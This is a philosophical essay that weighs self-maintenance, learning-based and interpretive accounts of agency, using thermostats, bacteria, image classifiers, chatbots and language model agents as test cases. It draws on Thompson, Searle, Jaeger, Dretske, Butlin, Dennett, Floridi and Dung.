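Suppose a program connected to a laboratory instrument prints "sucrose" when somebody puts sugar in the tray. It is right 99 times in 100, and it can identify thousands of substances that no bacterium can detect. But the label has no consequences for the program, whereas the bacterium starves if it keeps swimming the wrong way. If the program prints "sucrose" for a jar of salt, the mistake affects whoever uses the salt as sugar, and the program runs as before.

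The program will sit on a disk unchanged unless somebody deletes it, while the bacterium will fall apart unless it keeps feeding itself. This difference is probably the best answer to the objection that the program also has something at stake because its developers will delete it if it makes too many mistakes. According to that objection, accurate labels help keep the program in existence, as swimming towards sugar does for the bacterium.

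### From staying alive to being about something

Thompson moves from life to mind in five steps. Life is autopoiesis, autopoiesis brings a self into being, and a self brings with it a world of things that concern it. Having such a world amounts to sense-making, and sense-making is cognition in a minimal sense. If we add Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity and spell out what a critic of AI needs, the argument looks like this:

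1. A living cell continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up.
2. In doing so, it makes itself an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
3. Because the cell will stop existing unless certain conditions hold, some things around it are good for it and others are bad, whatever an observer thinks.
4. The cell regulates its behaviour accordingly, moving towards what is good for it and away from what is bad.
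5. To do this is to be directed at those things as good or bad, without the help of an interpreter.
6. Directedness of this kind is original intentionality, so a living cell has original intentionality.
7. Only systems that maintain themselves can have original intentionality.
8. Current AI systems do not maintain themselves, so they have at most derived intentionality.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly biological claims. Premise 3 derives norms from precariousness, and so has the difficulties already described. Premise 4 relies on Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity.

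Premise 5 moves from biology to the philosophy of mind. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote extensively about AI, objected in 2000 to the closely related claim that living is a form of cognition. She thought this claim confused cognition with adaptation and that we should use "cognition" more strictly. Thompson replies that an organism is adapted, in his sense, as long as it holds together, whereas cognition is the activity that keeps it together.

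This reply explains how Thompson uses the two words, but it doesn't give Boden a reason to use them in the same way. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011), points out that Thompson explicitly defines cognition as sense-making. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that bacteria have cognition, and someone who says that bacteria don't think isn't contradicting him. Similarly, Thompson himself calls it a hypothesis that intentionality arises from the organisation of self-maintaining systems. The hypothesis is attractive because intentionality must have started somewhere in evolution, and being drawn to food is a more likely beginning than the first spoken sentence. But there could be other explanations of how it started.

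Only premise 7 rules out machines, and premises 1 to 6 do not support it. Even if self-maintenance is one source of original intentionality, there may be others, just as rain and a hose can both make the ground wet.

Even if some kind of self-maintenance is necessary, it may not have to be the kind found in cells. Thompson counts the nervous system, the immune system and insect colonies as autonomous systems, although none of them produces a physical membrane. Wheeler argues that Thompson has to allow this, because if only systems that make their own material boundaries were autonomous, and only autonomous systems had cognition, the nervous system could not be the basis of cognition. Wheeler also imagines organisms whose smallest living units maintain themselves as units but do not produce a material boundary. He sees no reason to deny these organisms intentionality, as long as they could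 regulate their own condition.

Di Paolo suggests that a self-produced physical system can be at the centre of a perspective on the world. Wheeler considers the stronger claim that every perspective must have such a system at its centre, and replies that the imaginary organisms are a problem for that claim too. This seems right, and it means that lacking a metabolism would not by itself prevent an AI system from having intentionality, though having no self-sustaining organisation at all might.

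### Failing to get food and being wrong about food

The enactivist philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin distinguish directedness from content. A state has directedness if it targets something, as the bacterium's swimming targets sugar. It has content if it represents things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. A traveller's belief that the station is by the river has content, because it is false if the station is elsewhere. Hutto and Myin think that simple organisms have directedness without content, and that content requires public practices such as language.

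The bacterium illustrates the reason for separating the two. If its state has content, we should be able to say what that content is. It could be that sucrose is ahead, that food is ahead, or that more of whatever fits the receptor is ahead. Normally all three are true together, but when a useless chemical triggers the receptor, only the third is true. We cannot tell from the bacterium's need for food which of the three its state was about.

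An enactivist might answer that the bacterium's need does settle the matter, because the bacterium fails to get the food it needs. But failing is different from being wrong. A goalkeeper can judge correctly where the ball is going, dive that way and still miss it.

Some people who think that only organisms are agents accept this point about bacteria. According to Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a bacterium can follow a gradient and find no food at the top, but it is too simple to have a wrong model of the world. They reserve the term "cognitive system" for agents that can take the world to be a certain way whether or not it is, so they reject the idea that all living things are cognitive.

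Defenders of the self-maintenance account can reasonably say that directedness is enough for minimal agency, since nobody needs to credit bacteria with beliefs. But this limits what we can conclude about a chatbot from the sugar argument. If a chatbot produces the false sentence "Lisbon is in Spain", we want to know whether the sentence's meaning belongs in any sense to the chatbot or only to the people who read it. Hunger does not seem to settle this question about content. On some rival accounts, the answer depends instead on a system's history of learning.

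Sense-making is also different from feeling. The biologist Lynn Margulis wrote of conscious cells, but Thompson preferred to say that sense-making need not involve consciousness. So when enactivists say that sugar matters to a bacterium, they need not mean that the bacterium enjoys it. Thompson later concluded in *Could all life be sentient?* that there is still a gap between responding to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant, though he also found the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive.

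### Searle's room

John Searle's 1980 argument against machine understanding starts with language rather than life. He imagines himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rulebook to match their shapes with other shapes, which he copies out and passes back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle says that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. His answers mean something only because of the people who wrote the rules and the people outside who read what he passes back.

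One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics can insist that there would then be some understanding of Chinese in his head that he didn't know about. This sounds absurd, but nobody could memorise such a rulebook, so it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about somebody who had.

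Searle and the enactivists agree that a system does not have original intentionality just because observers find it useful to interpret it that way. They also agree that simulating a thing does not in general produce it; as Searle said, nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. Both think that the intentionality we know about has a biological origin.

Searle and enactivists disagree about what in biology matters. Searle attributed intentionality to the causal powers of brains and left it to scientists to find out what those powers are. He later gave the remark that his lawn was thirsty as an example of talking as if something had intentionality when it has none. An enactivist would take the remark more seriously, because grass needs water and its roots can grow towards it.

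The difference also affects which machines would count. Suppose engineers built an electronic device with all the relevant causal powers of a brain, and technicians did everything needed to keep it running. By Searle's standard it would understand, but an enactivist would ask what was at stake for it. Now suppose an ordinary computer program controlled a robot that had to find its own energy and repair its own body. Some enactivists might accept the robot as an agent, but Searle would not have accepted that it understood anything. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, he answered that the camera would only supply more symbols. Both arguments count against chatbots, but a critic who relies on both should say which of these machines would change her mind.

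### The claim that AI agents only imitate agency

Johannes Jaeger, who works at the University of Vienna, combines a biological account of agency with a view of symbols close to Searle's. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, a paper he later revised, argues that symbols have meaning only through the living agents who use them. He wants people to stop using the term "AI agent" and to call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry". We can set out his argument, together with its fuller development in the 2024 paper, as four premises and a conclusion:

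1. Organisms produce themselves, so they have goals of their own. Algorithms have only the goals that somebody else gives them.
2. In an organism, "software" and "hardware" produce each other. A computer keeps them apart, so an algorithm deals with the world only through interfaces that other people provide.
3. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill defined. Algorithms exist in a small world, where every problem is well defined from the start.
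4. To act in a large world, a system must find out what is relevant, and no algorithm can fully capture how organisms do this.
5. So algorithms can imitate agency, but they cannot have it.

Premise 1 comes from the self-maintenance account. Jaeger concedes that computer scientists have already simulated some kinds of self-producing organisation, including programs that rewrite their own rules. But he says that current AI systems do not work like this, and he warns that making them larger will not help, because they lack a particular kind of organisation. He is surely right about language models, since a network with ten times as many numerical settings is no closer to making its own chips.

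### Are computers cut off from the world?

Jaeger illustrates premise 2 with the way a cell uses its genes. A gene specifies the sequence of a protein, but the protein works only after it has folded, and it folds properly only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Some of these proteins then read the genes. A computer program, by contrast, does not build the processor that runs it. We can store the program, erase it, and load it on another machine, and it will work as well as before.

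This is a real difference between cells and computers, but it does not clearly cut computers off from the world. A running computer is a physical object that draws current, gives off heat, and exchanges signals with connected devices. When a language model agent deletes a file, it changes the physical state of a storage device, and it may detect that change when it next looks for the file.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms have effects, but he objects that these effects depend on sensors, motors and rules that people have supplied, whereas a cell makes its own receptors. But a woman with a cochlear implant hears through a microphone, a processor and electrodes that engineers designed, and this does not shut her off from the sounds around her. Jaeger would reply that she was already an agent before the operation. That is true, but it means that her connection to the world depends on something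 about her, not on who made the equipment.

Jaeger's own view of symbols is also a problem for this premise. Some physicists have suggested that every natural process is a computation. Jaeger replies that most physical processes have no symbolic content of their own, and that we impose symbols on them when we simulate them. The same should be true of the electrical activity in a computer. Apart from what its users take it to mean, that activity is just currents and voltages in the same world as everything else, so it isn't trapped in a realm of symbols.

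The argument seems to move between an algorithm, which is an abstract sequence of steps, and a machine that carries it out. An abstract algorithm cannot physically interact with anything, but neither can a recipe, or a genome written out as a string of letters. We should compare a living cell with a running computer. Jaeger could answer that the currents in the computer are not about anything. He may be right, but the separation of software from hardware doesn't show it.

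### Finding out what is relevant

Jaeger takes the distinction between large and small worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in 1954. Chess is a small world because its rules fix the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning, and nothing outside the game affects them. A woman who comes home and smells gas is in a large world. Without being given a list, she has to notice that the lit candle, the window and perhaps the neighbour asleep upstairs matter, and ignore the colour of the tiles and thousands of other things. Jaeger and colleagues call picking out what matters "relevance realisation".

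What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues compare two organisms that live in water, a single-celled paramecium and a porpoise. At the paramecium's scale, water is like syrup, and the paramecium has to drill through it. A porpoise hardly notices how thick water is, but it needs a streamlined body because of how water flows around it. A physicist could describe the water the same way in both cases and leave out what each organism has to deal with.

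Their main argument that algorithms cannot do this is a regress. Suppose a program searches for the best response to the smell of gas. It needs a set of options and a set of features of the room to consider. If it uses another search to find these, that search needs its own options and features, and so on. Rules of thumb don't seem to help. "If you smell gas, put out any flames" is a good rule, but to apply it one must already have picked out the smell and the flames as relevant. Relevant things also have no property in common, just as no trait makes an organism fit in every environment.

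Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can do this because they have needs and constantly trade off competing strategies, such as looking for new food and using up what they have already found. A bacterium may come across sugar and poison in the same place, and be drawn and repelled at once. Its response changes its situation, and so changes what it can do next. The organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep altering one another, and Jaeger and colleagues think that no algorithm could completely capture this process.

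The regress is a good argument against a program that has to work out what is relevant by searching through an explicit list, but a weaker one against programs in general. The bacterium escapes the regress because it has receptors for only certain chemicals, so it never has to choose which chemicals to consider. Natural selection settled that in advance. Training can likewise settle in advance which features of its input a neural network responds to, without anybody listing them or the network having to search for them.

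### How free is a bacterium?

If a program cannot be an agent because its responses are fixed in advance, it is hard to see how a bacterium can be one. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's swimming as an "evolved automatism" that leaves few alternatives and very little flexibility. They think a bacterium can gain a new model of its surroundings only through natural selection, not by learning. It does not intend anything or know what it is doing. Yet they say that a bacterium changing course to find food and avoid poison is realising what is relevant just as much as a person who deliberates.

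One reply is that the bacterium's automatism serves the bacterium, whereas a program's routine serves its users. This may well be the difference that matters, but it comes from premise 1 and doesn't show that the bacterium lives in a larger world than the program.

Jaeger and colleagues also emphasise evolution. Over many generations, a bacterium's descendants can acquire abilities and ways of life that nobody could have listed beforehand. But these changes occur across a long line of bacteria, while the agent is supposed to be the single bacterium swimming towards the sugar. That bacterium may divide within the hour, and until then it can only determine what is relevant using the receptors and responses it already has.

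They could say that the bacterium still lives in a large world, since things it cannot detect may kill it. But a flood that no program predicted can destroy a computer too. If only the bacterium's case counts as an encounter with a large world, this must be because survival matters to the bacterium and not to the computer, which brings us back to premise 1 again.

### What follows if relevance cannot be formalised

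To support premise 4, Jaeger and colleagues appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Roughly, Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether we should be surprised if the large world cannot be completely formalised either. They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models can capture parts of a living system but never the whole.

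The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy, because his theorems are about proofs in formal systems, and picking out a candle as relevant in a room full of gas is not a proof. Even if they are right that nobody could ever write down a complete theory of relevance, an algorithm might still be able to pick out what is relevant in the situations it meets. Nobody could list everything that might ever count as a weed, since that depends on the garden and the gardener, but a machine could still be good at weeding. Organisms also misjudge what is relevant, as when moths fly into candles or people fail to notice the smell of gas.

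Jaeger and colleagues say explicitly that algorithms can approximate or mimic relevance realisation but cannot capture all of it. This is a careful claim, but it makes the conclusion less dramatic than it sounds. If the approximation could be very good, premise 4 would put no clear limit on what machines can do, and would imply only that they were imitating relevance realisation when they did it.

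Whether simulating a process also carries it out depends on the process. A calculator that simulates somebody adding 2 and 2 really adds them, at least in the sense that matters to anyone who wants the answer, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. Finding what is relevant seems to fall between these cases. If a language model agent searches ten thousand files and picks out the one with the faulty line, it has really found that line, and we can check. It doesn't follow that the line was relevant to the agent, as food is relevant to a bacterium. Jaeger's use of the word "mimicry" is convincing when applied to relevance to the agent, but not when applied to finding the line.

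### Unfamiliar tasks and the open world

Jaeger's 2023 paper lists seven components of general intelligence, and he thinks that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be formalised. The other four are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He concludes that algorithms "cannot compete with us" in situations that call for such abilities.

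Since the paper was written, people have begun to give language model agents vaguely worded tasks that take hours, and models have improved greatly on the original ARC puzzles. Even when each puzzle is unfamiliar, the puzzles are weak evidence about how models would cope with large worlds, because the designer has already put everything relevant on a small grid of coloured squares and left out everything else. The solver works in a small world with an unknown rule.

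Agents that do open-ended work provide a better case. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a program until it passes a test, and the agent discovers that the program is correct and the test is wrong. If it reports this instead of breaking the program to satisfy the test, it has rejected the user's framing of the problem, which algorithms supposedly cannot do. Jaeger might reply that the agent's training data contained many faulty tests, but an experienced programmer has also seen many, and we don't conclude that she only appears to recognise one.

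Jaeger could also reply that the agent's success is beside the point, because nothing is relevant to a system that needs nothing. He says that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". No performance on any task, however open-ended, could refute that. But if this is why AI systems are not agents, the argument doesn't need the contrast between large and small worlds. A machine that handled ill-defined problems better than any person would still not be an agent, and a bacterium that could respond to only one chemical would be.

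## Accounts of agency that do not require self-maintenance

If agency comes from need, a machine that needs nothing cannot be an agent. Philosophers who reject that premise must find another difference between an agent and a pocket calculator, and several have looked for it in learning.

### Dretske and the red pellets

In work published between 1985 and 1999, the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an action is behaviour governed by thought. His account is less demanding than Davidson's because he required very little for something to count as a thought. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. At first this state has no special connection with eating. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste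 good, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state.

For an output to be an action, on Dretske's account, three conditions must hold:

1. Some internal state of the system tracks a feature of the world, as the bird's visual state tracks red pellets.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state tracks that feature.

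If the bird's visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would have brought no more food than pecking at any other time, and the bird would not have formed the habit. So the fact that the state indicates red pellets helps to explain why the bird now pecks. For Dretske, this is enough to make the state a thought that there are red pellets in front of the bird. It also gives him a rival account of original intentionality, since the bird's learning makes the thought about pellets without anyone having to interpret it.

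A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the cold, but it did not learn to turn on the heating, because someone in a factory connected the two. Dretske's example from nature was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season, but the plant never learned to respond to it. A bacterium also fails Dretske's learning requirement if natural selection fixed its response to sugar.

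Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but admits that there is more to say in its defence. Räz (2016) tries to defend it in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that an agent must control what it does, that this means owning the mechanism behind its behaviour, and that a system comes to own such a mechanism by learning. In his example, a program has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before moving left or right. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and has to learn to move the same way as the attacker. As it learns, control passes from the designers to the program.

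This describes well what the designers give up, but it works less well as a general account of agency. A young spider that has never seen a web can build one, fitting the threads to whatever gap it finds. It would be odd to say that the web-building merely happens to the spider. Räz accepts a similar consequence for humans, saying that none of us was an agent at birth.

### Why an image classifier passes

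Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions include too much. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a photograph, gives each category a probability, and receives the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical settings so that the correct label gets a higher probability next time. After enough photographs, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training has preserved the pattern's effect on the output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, so on Dretske's account each label it gives is an action.

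Dretske would not have welcomed this result. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

Butlin thinks AlexNet is not an agent because it doesn't pursue any goal. Its function is to classify images, but a heart has a function too, and nobody thinks a heart is an agent. He explains this verdict by pointing to how classifiers learn.

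### Learning where an action leads

On Butlin's account, an agent produces outputs for their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. More exactly, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. A process that involves learning has led it to respond to different inputs with different outputs, at least in some cases.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. It draws on information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to bring about a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

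Reinforcement learning systems meet both conditions. One method, Q-learning, was part of a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect in total if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it revises the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the system has received, s′ is the state it has reached, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action available there. The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the new estimate based on R and Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate, α, determines how much of that gap the update closes.

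Imagine a robot in a hallway (s1). It can pick up a coin (a3), which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go through a door (a2), which gives no reward. The door leads to a room (s2), where the robot can open a chest (a4), which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All the estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount is 0.9. Suppose the robot goes through the door and opens the chest in each of two episodes.

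| Step | Reward | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, door | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] | Q(s1, a2) = 0 |
| First trip, chest | 10 | 0 + 0.5 × [10 − 0] | Q(s2, a4) = 5 |
| Second trip, door | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] | Q(s1, a2) = 2.25 |
| Second trip, chest | 10 | 5 + 0.5 × [10 − 5] | Q(s2, a4) = 7.5 |

The door pays nothing on either trip. But on the second trip its estimate rises to 2.25, because the robot now expects 5 from the chest behind it. The coin pays 1 and leads nowhere, so its estimate can approach 1 but never exceed it. The robot will therefore choose the door over the coin, and it will do so because of where the door leads. With more trips, the estimate for the door approaches 9. (The robot does have to explore. If it took the coin first and from then on always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would never try the door.)

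The term γQ(s′, a′) lets the robot learn to value the door because it leads to the chest. AlexNet's training has no such term. It compares the output for each photograph with the correct label, and the output does not affect which photograph comes next. Even if labelling a panda "cat" did bring ten easy pictures, AlexNet could not learn to exploit this, because its training takes no account of what comes next. AlexNet also receives the right answer every time, whereas nobody tells the robot that the door is the right choice.

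On Butlin's account, agency requires more than learning from reward. He does not count a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best as an agent, because its choices don't change what it can do next. He also excludes a program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied, because it has learned nothing.

Of the five opening cases, the thermostat and the image classifier are not agents on Butlin's account. Neither is the bacterium, unless it learns during its lifetime. Butlin does not test his account on organisms, but he says it would count in the account's favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. In 2022 he denied that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, so whether a chatbot or a language model agent qualifies depends on its further training.

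### Two robots that behave alike

Suppose we record what the trained robot does in each state and use supervised learning to train a second robot to do the same. Both robots walk past the coin and go through the door. Butlin says only the original robot is an agent. It goes through the door because it learned what the door leads to, whereas the second robot does so because its training examples showed that action.

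This is harder to accept than his verdict on AlexNet. Someone who wanted to predict the two robots, or keep them away from the chest, would have no reason to treat them differently. Butlin relies on a comparison with biology, where a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, and that is why there are hearts now. Perhaps a robot's history can give it a goal in the same way. That is reasonable if we call something an agent in order to explain how it came to behave as it does. But Butlin also accepts that an exact copy of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, whereas most of us would think it was one if it asked for a glass of water.

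We could instead base agency on what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would follow from different actions, and allows that artificial systems may have it. This account would count the creature from the swamp as an agent. But it would exclude the robot with the coin and the chest, because the robot stores the number 2.25 for the door but no record that the door leads to the room. Butlin deliberately includes systems like this. He thinks agency depends on whether information about consequences shaped the behaviour, even if the system does not represent those consequences when it acts.

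### Burge and the whole organism

Burge's primitive agency is behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities, and it does not depend on learning. A paramecium eats by turning its body so that its gullet faces the food, and Burge counts this as something the paramecium does. Proteins passing through its membrane are not an action, because they involve only a part of it. Shivering in a person and freezing in the headlights in a deer involve the whole animal, but they are not actions either, because Burge thinks that neither response comes from the animal's central capacities.

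We know roughly where to look for central capacities in an animal with a brain, but a paramecium has no nervous system. Its nucleus is a poor candidate for the centre because it helps to regulate almost everything in the cell, including processes that Burge does not count as actions, and bacteria have no nucleus. Burge offered his description as a guide to clear examples, not as a definition. It is useful for animals but doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases.

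Burge would probably have to accept the bacterium as an agent, since it swims as a whole and its sensing and movement work together. The philosopher Fulda considers bacteria too adaptive to be mere machines, but says they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognitive agents have. For him, agency is the capacity to respond to opportunities for action in one's surroundings, and it doesn't require cognition.

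Taken literally, Burge's account excludes the other four cases because they are not organisms. Without that restriction, the thermostat and the classifier still fail because they have nothing to coordinate, and the chatbot has little to coordinate. But a language model agent uses one network to direct its searches, edits and tests towards a single result. That looks rather like central coordination, so anyone who excludes the agent should explain why only an organism's coordination counts.

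### Dennett and Floridi

When we play chess against a computer, we predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will take our queen if it can, because tracing what happens in its circuits would be hopeless. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that where it works reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

The same approach works for the language model agent. When a test fails, the best guess is that the agent will try to make it pass. The approach also works for the chatbot and, in a simpler way, for the bacterium. Dennett included the thermostat too, though only among the simplest and least interesting cases. Saying that it wants the room to be 19 degrees adds almost nothing to saying that its metal strip bends in the cold. It is more doubtful whether the approach works for the image classifier. We can say that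 it "believes" a photograph shows a cat, but it is hard to find anything it wants, except perhaps to give the right label.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what this stance shows. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), if we cannot adequately explain what AI systems do without treating them as agents, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is much more cautious, recommending the stance because it lets us describe the systems precisely "without exaggerated philosophical claims".

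A description can be useful even if it is false. For example, navigators find their way by treating the stars as points on a great turning sphere that does not exist. We can explain why this method works without the sphere, so its success is not evidence that the sphere exists. A similar explanation may apply to language models. They learn from text by people who have goals, so we might be able to predict them by assuming they have goals even if they only reproduce patterns in that text. But it is not obvious that this explains how a system can keep working towards a result despite unforeseen errors. Success in predicting a system by assuming it has goals is some evidence of agency, and this evidence is stronger the less the system's behaviour resembles its training data.

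*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that AI agents are not known to have beliefs or desires as philosophers have traditionally understood them, and suggests that they therefore lack genuine agency. But AI agents could have beliefs without our knowing it. Dennett would add that we find out about anyone's beliefs by successfully predicting what they do.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, separates agency from intelligence. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it responds. None of these abilities requires understanding. Floridi later described ChatGPT as a case of agency without intelligence, though a chatbot does nothing between messages. The thermostat fails the 2004 test because it changes state only when the temperature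 does, and a trained classifier fails because it neither acts unprompted nor changes its rules. The language model agent passes if the notes it writes for itself count as new rules, and the bacterium passes if changes in its sensitivity do.

Whether learning programs count as agents depends partly on how we choose to look at them. Someone watching a program learn a game sees its rules for choosing moves change, while someone reading its code sees one fixed rule for updating numbers. Floridi and Sanders accepted this and defined agency relative to the features of a system that an observer considers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, and that the same is true of every property that Barandiaran and colleagues thought essential to agency. If this is right, requiring self-maintenance does not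 make agency independent of the observer. Agency still need not be a matter of opinion. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who measures it from the platform should get the same answer.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single property can do everything we want from the concept of agency. He describes each system by its position on five dimensions:

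- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system aims for in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: the system can start behaving without somebody activating it and, at a higher level, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Direct impact: the system affects the world without needing somebody else to carry out its outputs.
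- Planning: the system has learned to do things for their instrumental value, as Butlin requires, and at a higher level can carry out long plans.
- Acting for reasons: the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has very little direct impact but can plan and reflect as well as anybody. However, Dung thinks the other dimensions depend on goal-directedness. A robot that moved at random would start moving by itself and affect its surroundings, but it would not be an agent because it would have no goal.

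Each dimension also has levels. The robot with the coin and the chest has goals in a minimal sense, but it learns values for actions, and psychologists would call this kind of control habitual. Suppose somebody empties the chest after the robot's second trip. On the third trip, the robot raises its estimate for the door to 4.5 as it enters the room, before it finds the chest empty. It may keep going back for several more trips. A system that represented the chest as its reason for going through the door could stop as soon as it found the chest empty. Researchers test animals similarly, by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether a trained animal still works for it.

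Dung uses Dennett's approach to decide whether a system has minimal goals, and concludes that all living things and chess programs do. Pocket calculators do not, because a calculator has no state that it keeps seeking out. He credits a bacterium with goals, autonomy and direct impact, but not with planning or acting for reasons. He says ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and lacks direct impact because it only produces text. He nevertheless credits large language models with the goal of predicting text accurately. It's hard to see how this differs from a calculator's "goal" of adding correctly, since a language model predicting the next word is not seeking out or maintaining any state either. If we allow it, we should probably also say that an image classifier has the goal of labelling photographs accurately.

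Dung does not discuss thermostats, but his definitions seem to give a thermostat the same minimal profile as a bacterium. The thermostat keeps the room at 19 degrees when somebody opens a window, switches itself on, and warms the room without help. The bacterium copes with more kinds of situation, but that is a difference of degree. None of the five dimensions concerns whether the system has anything at stake.

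This omission is partly deliberate. Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that ruled them out could not describe how AI systems differ in agency. But we can compare how lifelike dolls are without assuming that any might be alive. Similarly, Dung's dimensions may be a good way to compare AI systems even if the self-maintenance account is right and those systems are not agents.

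Applied to the five cases, the accounts give the following verdicts.

| Account | Thermostat | Image classifier | Bacterium | Chatbot | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's conditions | No | Yes | No, unless it learns | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin | No | No | No, unless it learns | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Burge | No | No | Probably | No | No, unless machines can qualify |
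| Dennett | Barely | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | Barely | Doubtful | Yes, minimally | Yes, minimally | Yes |

On all of these accounts except Burge's, the case for agency is at least as strong for the language model agent as for the bacterium. So someone who thinks that the bacterium is an agent and the language model agent is not will probably need either something like the self-maintenance account or a rule that only organisms can be agents.

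### Whose goal is it?

A self-maintenance theorist can accept the whole account of the coin and the chest and still deny that the robot is an agent. The robot found its own way to the reward, but a person decided what counted as a reward when she set the chest's value at 10 and the coin's at 1. If she had swapped the numbers, the robot would have learned to take the coin and been no better or worse off. This is why Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept a system that optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency.

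The usual reply is that organisms did not choose their goals either. Dretske's bird learned to eat red pellets because it liked the taste, but it liked the taste because natural selection favoured birds that enjoyed nourishing food, not because it decided to. If an agent has to be the source of its own goals, the bird is not an agent.

Whether a goal comes from a person or from natural selection cannot be what decides if it is a system's own. The two origins do differ. A thermostat has its goal because a householder wanted a warm room, whereas nobody wanted pellets eaten before there were birds to eat them. But shepherds have bred collies for generations because they wanted their sheep rounded up. A collie that runs round a flock is still doing something, and the goal seems to be as much hers as any dog's goal is.

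A better answer is that the bird's liking for food now serves the bird, wherever that liking came from, whereas the reward does nothing for the robot. But animals' goals don't always serve them. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their brains, and some of them went without food to do it. Pressing the lever was plainly something the rats did, even though an experimenter had arranged the reward and it did them no good.

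The self-maintenance theorist will say that the rats were already agents because they maintained themselves in other ways. Even if they were, an agent can then pursue a goal that somebody else set up and that does nothing for its survival, so these features of the robot's reward do not disqualify it from agency. The theorist must instead object that the robot does not maintain itself at all, which appeals to a condition that Butlin and Dung do not accept. The reply about evolution therefore defeats the simple objection that an AI system's goals come from somebody else, but it does not show that the robot's goals are its own.

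Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that rewards come from evolution. But they think evolution is only part of an account of agency in reinforcement learning, though a necessary part, and they look for the rest in the origin of life. Natural selection can only work on things that already persist and reproduce, so it cannot explain the first of them. This is a good reason to think that self-maintenance came before learned goals in the history of life. It is a weaker reason to think that every later agent must have it, because later agents may not need everything the first ones did.

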